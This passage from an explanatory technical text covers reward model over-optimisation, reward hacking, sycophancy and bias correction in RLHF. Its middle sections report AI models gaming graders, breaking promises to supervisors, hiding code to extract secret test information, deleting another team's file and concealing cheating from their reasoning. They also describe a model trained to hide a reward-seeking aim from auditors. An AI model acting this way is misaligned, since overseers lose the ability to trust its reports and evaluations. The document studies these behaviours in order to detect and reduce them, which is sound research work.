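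That fraction applies when each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a case where the score is true quality plus independent noise, both in the same units. The true gain is then only 0.36 of the score's gain, the square of the correlation, because the noise makes the scores more spread out than true quality. The true gain is still 1.06 standard deviations of true quality.

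With these bell curves, choosing from more outputs never makes the chosen one worse on average. The top scorer of 1,000 outputs is better on average than the top scorer of 16, though its score still overstates its quality. Quality falls only if the outputs with the very highest scores are worse on average than those with merely high scores. This can happen if the reward model makes rare but enormous mistakes, or if optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the model learned from.

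The next table adds such a mistake. One output in 1,000 scores higher than any ordinary output, although its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average.

| Outputs per prompt | True gain, bell curves only | True gain with the rare mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | −0.55 |

With 16 outputs, the chance that an overrated one wins is 1.6%, so a developer could easily miss the problem. With 1,000 outputs, the chance is 63%. The average score keeps rising, so the last row is a case of over-optimisation, where the proxy reward goes up while the gold reward goes down.

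### Early measurements of over-optimisation

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured how optimising against a reward model affected summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies using penalties of different strengths, and human labellers compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the higher-scoring summaries less than the lower-scoring ones.

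OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's shorter account of the work, gives an example. A 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a vulgar demand for a change of policy. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. The reward model's training data probably contained few good examples beyond that point.

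Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures a summary's word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

Human judgments are too expensive for tracing whole curves, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, mostly without a drift penalty, and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

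With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger a makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it peak sooner. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The gain disappears at 25 nats, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples, so limited compute usually stops best-of-n before then. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

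Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because it implies an infinitely fast gain there.

Larger proxy models gave higher gold rewards and over-optimised less. More data also helped, although proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

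Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that, at the same average reward, the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, but the trained policy had drifted further from the starting model. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

The gold reward in these experiments was a GPT-3 model trained on human choices, and the proxies had the same architecture. The curves don't show the gold model's own mistakes, or cases where labellers chose something other than what they wanted. With real users, quality could start to fall earlier than the gold reward does.

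### How the limit depends on the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b change with the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues tied the divergence a developer can usefully spend to the number of comparisons. In the simplified model described earlier, with s again the standard deviation of answer quality, a policy trained on M comparisons with a divergence of at most K nats satisfies

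$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. It represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

K limits the gain even with a perfect scorer. For any positive number t, a shift of K nats can raise average quality by at most K/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). Best-of-16 shifts the distribution by 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Selecting by true quality gains 1.77 standard deviations, so best-of-n comes close to the most that any method could achieve with the same drift.

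The other limit, explained earlier, comes from the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further drift can't raise this limit, but it does give the policy more room to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The formula predicts only that the gains stop, and any fall in quality comes from those mistakes.

A developer rarely knows p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a limit than for setting one. Suppose people's ratings peak at 6 nats when the scorer has learned from 10,000 comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons of the same kind should raise that peak by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, this raises the limit from about 1,100 samples to about 11,000, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

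The experiments support the predicted growth in the best achievable gain more directly than they support this rule for K. In them, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt to imitate the best policy under a drift penalty. They list training real policies and using human preferences as future work.

### Penalties and early stopping

Choosing β well requires information that the reward model doesn't provide. In the example with three answers, suppose the clear answer deserves its score of 1 but the long one is as worthless as the vague one. Average true quality then equals the share of clear answers, which is 0.25 for the reference model, 0.31 with β at 2, 0.29 with β at 1 and 0.08 with β at 0.5. The average score rises at every step, from 0.40 to 2.74, so it can't be used to find where quality peaks.

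Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped no more than early stopping. When they varied the penalty's weight, β, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve as runs without one, but settled at an earlier point on it. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

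A developer can use either early stopping or a penalty, provided someone checks the policy with a measure that wasn't used in training. The simplest way is to save versions at several divergences from the reference model, have people compare each with that model, and keep the one they like best. DeepSeek used a cruder kind of early stopping when it limited preference rewards to 400 steps of R1's training. A penalty has the practical advantage of working even when nobody is reading outputs, such as overnight.

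KL divergence measures how unlikely a change is under the reference model, not how much the change matters. If the reference model adds a certain sentence to one answer in 20, a policy that always adds it has a KL divergence of about ln 20, or 3 nats, from the reference model. The figure is the same whether the sentence is a polite closing or dangerous medical advice, so someone still needs to read the outputs even when the divergence is low.

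### Ensembles and cautious scores

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and a strange one 3.0, 0.4 and −0.1. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.1 compared with 1.0. The developer could instead use the lowest score, which is 0.8 for the ordinary answer and −0.1 for the strange one. Another option is to subtract a multiple of the spread from the average. Since each Bradley-Terry model has its own zero point for every prompt, the developer should subtract each model's average over the same set of outputs for that prompt before combining the scores.

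This fails when the scorers share a mistake. If all three had given the strange answer a score of about 3, caution would have changed nothing. Reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same labels are likely to share many mistakes, so using different starting models and labellers should help more than adding extra copies.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or cautious scores reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), who show theoretically that training on ordinary fitted scores can fail where training on deliberately low estimates succeeds, as long as the data cover the right outputs. These findings are a good reason to try an ensemble when running several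 scorers is affordable, but they don't justify training for longer without checking.

### Fresh labels

Collecting new judgments on the current policy's outputs deals more directly with the problem of a scorer that learned from an earlier policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the scorer before each, every round covers d/k, and the total gold reward is

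$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Using k rounds instead of one adds bd log k. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 6, one round gives 3.85 and four rounds give 5.51. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, here 0.83, so each extra round of labelling adds less than the one before.

The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. It must also fail at some point, because the formula implies unlimited gains from ever smaller rounds. Fresh labels can't remove ordinary noise, which is part of *a*. The benefit is also less reliable with real labellers, as Ziegler and colleagues' mixed results showed.

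When people can label only a few hundred pairs per round, it makes sense to choose outputs whose scores have risen most since the last round, because those are the most likely to exploit a mistake in the reward model.

### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

A policy can exploit a scorer without representing it. But a capable language model may also learn that something grades its work and try to produce whatever that grader scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a July study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. The study concerns graders in general, which can be reward models in training, automatic checks in tests or monitors watching models in use. Its experiments used an automated grader of code.

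Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it usually looks like good behaviour. If the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader do the same thing. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another.
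2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks, which didn't mention the preferences, and compared the styles they used.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how far the model favors the grader over users. Documents that describe only the grader's preferences would not isolate this, because a model might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

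To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. But the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

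They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

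Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
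| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion changed this little, but learning that it rewarded honesty made the model break its promise much less often. The model could keep its promise, but how often it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

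Cheating during training seems to strengthen the tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The o3 results come from unfinished versions of an older model, and subtle differences between the document sets could have affected the results. But Højmark and colleagues also list signs of similar behaviour in newer models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader, including some where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret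 tests.

The usual checks on reward model training are weaker when the model has learned what its graders look for. It may do well on the reward model and the final evaluation, then behave differently where it detects no sign of grading. Tests should therefore include tasks with no sign of a grader, and someone should inspect what the model did as well as its final answer.

### How often current models exploit scoring

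Recent tests show that models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

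Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a score. Its definition includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating and found it in every one. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of attempts, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, the highest, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This cheating broke the rules of a test and didn't involve a learned reward model.

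OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company had changed its training in several ways, including better grading of outputs during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

All these rates come from finished models, after their developers had tried to train the cheating out. We can infer little from them about how often a policy finds mistakes in a scorer during training, when developers have to deal with them. Anthropic, whose models are among the best in Gray Swan's test, says that reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance.

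## Finding and correcting what a reward model wrongly rewards

Training a policy strengthens whatever the reward model rewards, including habits that nobody meant to encourage. Common ones are writing long answers, formatting them tidily, sounding confident and agreeing with the user. A developer can find a bias toward these habits by testing the reward model alone, but has to look at a policy's outputs to tell whether a correction worked.

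### How an unwanted preference gets in

Some biases come from the labellers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

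Others are accidents of the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several Skywork reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or the answers with lists may have been better in other ways. The labels don't distinguish the two explanations, and a list is easier for a network to detect than clear thinking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression. One number can't represent truthfulness, tone and safety separately, so the model ends up rewarding easily detected features that often accompany quality instead of quality itself. These features are also easier for a policy to produce.

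A reward model also inherits biases from the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained from Llama and from Google's Gemma with the same preference pairs and settings. When scoring words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The probabilities that the original language models gave these words already differed in the same way.

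Training on 77,000 pairs narrowed the difference, but only for about the first third of training. With another dataset, reducing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The same amount of data did not close the gap between scorers built from Qwen and those built from either of the other two, so a developer can't count on more labels to remove an inherited bias.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Length bias no longer always favours long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older reward model, built from a small model called DeBERTa,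 did no better than chance with the ordinary correct answers but usually scored the padded ones above the wrong answers. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the models now sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a padded correct one.

A reward model's strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. But people also liked structure, and the models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of the formatting pairs. They disagreed with the majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs.

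To test the effect of expressed confidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. All five scorers gave a blunt wrong answer a higher score than the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such a scorer can raise its reward by sounding certain, whether or not it is likely to be right.

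They also found that scores varied slightly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better policies from scorers in the policy's own model family.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People without internet access also became less reliable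 as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096.

Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did best and the old DeBERTa model did worst, but a recent Llama-based model was almost as bad, at 58%.

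It's less clear how much of this comes from human labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with users who were right separately from agreement with users who were wrong. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user's claims in three sets of human comparisons. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

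| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or personal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or personal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. The Chatbot Arena votes are the worrying exception. They came from users choosing the answer they liked, while Community Alignment sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. How developers collect preferences therefore seems to matter.

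Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these labels, but training can greatly strengthen a weak preference, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%. With β at 0.2, that preference alone could raise how often a policy gives the more agreeable of two answers from 50% to 85%.

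Sycophancy in a finished product can come from the prompt as well as from the reward model. Across 14 language models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with no further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

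The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a made-up example, suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.6 on the main signal, and each of three changes moves the total by 0.25 in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.35 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.15 after all three.

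OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to the reward.

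OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the later account, it said it would also change its launch process by testing for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good.

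### Testing one feature at a time

A developer can look for such a preference in the scorer before training a policy. In a matched-pair test, two answers differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues' version works like this:

1. Choose a feature, such as flattery, and collect prompts and answers.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature while keeping the content.
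3. Have it rewrite the result again to take the feature out. The test compares the two rewritten answers, because rewriting also changes other things, such as rhythm and word choice, and a comparison with the original would mix those changes in.
4. Score both answers.
5. Ask several people which answer in each pair is better.

Suppose a developer tests a flattering opening sentence on four questions about bicycles:

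| Question | Plain answer | With flattery | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat tyre | 2.1 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
| Squeaky brakes | 1.4 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Loose chain | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.7 |
| Stuck pedal | 1.9 | 2.2 | +0.3 |

The flattering version scores higher in three out of four pairs, by an average of 0.35. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.35 means that people should choose the flattering version 59% of the time. If they choose it only 40% of the time, the gap should be ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the reward model overvalues the flattering sentence by about 0.76 points. A real test needs far more pairs. With 100 pairs, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

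The developer should also count disagreements on individual pairs, because the scorer and people can choose flattery equally often but in different pairs. If each chooses it in 50 of 100 pairs, they may agree on every pair or on none. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' flattery pairs, people chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time. Reward models chose it about as often, while prompted language model judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

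A matched-pair test can only examine features that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find candidate features from the scorer's choices. The method generates possible explanations for the scores of 50 answer pairs, uses altered answers to filter them, and groups those that remain. For one 7-billion-parameter scorer, it identified six suspected biases, including rewards for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

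### Scoring every one-word answer

If the answer is a single token, a developer can test every possible answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the Llama-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones.

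Two scorers from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based one put forms of "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", a bias that could be found without anyone suspecting it first. The scorers probably learned to treat the words themselves as bad because they often appear in rejected answers in safety data.

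Many of the reward models also gave higher scores to more common words, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. This bias, too, seems to come from pretraining, which teaches a model how frequent words are.

The researchers compared the scorers with people using data from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. The scorers' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's rankings. Five of the scorers ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. One-word answers are very different from ordinary chat, but the researchers found similar patterns when they searched for longer high-scoring answers.

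### Turning a reward model into a rubric

To see what a reward model favours in full answers, OpenAI developed ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe it as a search for a written rubric that leads an ordinary language model judge to make the same choices as the reward model. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability that the first is better, and so does the judge with the rubric in front of it. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the two sets of probabilities as close as possible, measured by KL divergence. Each round has four steps:

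1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's choices match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the attempts and rewrites the writer's instructions to include what worked.

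The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The general users' rubric gave most weight to relevance and to concrete results such as code or lists, which it rewarded "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It favoured answers that confidently confirmed the user's premise and marked down some refusals to guess. The experts' rubric gave more weight to accuracy and exact instructions. It favoured short refusals and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

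Training on the general users' preferences alone could therefore encourage the kind of flattery seen in the GPT-4o update. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, though, because the two groups also saw different prompts and answers.

ARGO also showed that a reward model for web pages gave more weight to content, layout and typography than to whether a page worked. The model was trained on people's comparisons of how pages with the same content looked. In one pair, it scored the better-looking page higher even though some of that page's buttons were broken. A separate test that clicks the buttons would catch this problem.

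The rubric is only an approximation. For the general users, the rubrics matched about 76% of the reward model's choices on new pairs, leaving roughly a quarter unexplained. A criterion can also help predict choices without being what the reward model responds to, so a suspicious one should get a matched-pair test. ARGO learns a single rubric for each area, which may be too coarse when a sales report and a legal document need different things. Sodhi and colleagues don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric would produce a better policy.

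An audit can also start from a trained policy. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on many of these biases and to conceal this. The model also acted on biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

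### Which corrections improve the outputs?

Removing one bias from the score can push the policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with the simplest correction for length, a fixed penalty per token. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on a Skywork reward model's score minus λ per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
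| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem. The penalty may have had this effect partly because hedges make answers longer. At λ = 8, an eight-token hedge lowers the score by 0.64 points, in addition to whatever the reward model already deducts for sounding unsure.

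Tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected scorer can improve one policy and harm another that starts from a different reference model, even though the scorer's test results are identical in both cases. The effect depends on how the scorer rates the answers that each policy moves towards, and the fixed set may contain few of those.

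A review of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five cases, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better outputs but not a full check for side effects, and the remaining 13 didn't measure whether outputs improved. The review recommends running best-of-n or a short training run from at least two reference models of different families, and tracking length, stated confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

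**Length adjustment** works better when it targets the reward model's internal representation of length. Fein and colleagues subtract the average vector for ordinary answers from the average vector for padded ones, which gives a direction p that they scale to length 1. They then remove that direction from each answer's vector h before the last layer computes the score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

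The earlier vector (2, 1, −1) scored 1.2 with weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). If p is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then p · h is 2, the new vector is (0.8, −0.6, −1), and the score falls to −0.04.

When the corrected scorers chose among 64 answers, the average strength of the link between length and score within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Four of the five scorers did better on a chat test that adjusts for length, and average accuracy on maths rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. These results cover only selecting answers, and training a policy would be a harder test. Each direction also corrects only one bias. A similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging, but the correction for agreement with the user failed because removing that direction also made the scorers less likely to favour answers that agreed with users who were right.

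**Balancing the training data** addresses the cause of a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the version with more padding, jargon or flattery was labelled as worse, and trained the scorer further. Its disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while its RewardBench score stayed about the same. *RewardExplainer* also reports lower bias in three scorers after training on the biases it had found. Both results are about the scorer, so they don't show that a policy would improve. Su and colleagues provide better evidence from images. Their pairs, each with one picture and two captions, made the trained generator more accurate. Balancing doesn't remove biases that nobody thought to balance, and it can overcorrect, as happened with length in the newer scorers.

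**Added criteria** can help or harm. Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The Claude 2 reward model then selected more truthful answers. Without the exchange, about 75% of the answers it selected on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic, even when it chose from 4,096 answers, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth.

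Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a well-meant criterion can reward bad answers. They asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained small Llama policies on rubrics for 20 such values and on rubrics for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original values and 36.9% with their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. A rubric that rewards support should therefore say that the answer must still correct false claims. Training with Ban and colleagues' image checklists improved the generator, but a policy can still exploit whatever the criteria omit.

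**Averaging several scorers** can cancel out biases that point in opposite directions. Combining the old DeBERTa scorer with a newer one might reduce length bias, since one gives padded answers higher scores and the other gives them lower scores. Combining Llama-based and Gemma-based scorers could likewise offset differences in their values. But all five of Fein and colleagues' scorers rated blunt answers above hedged ones and sometimes rewarded agreement with a user who was wrong, so an average of the five would keep both biases.
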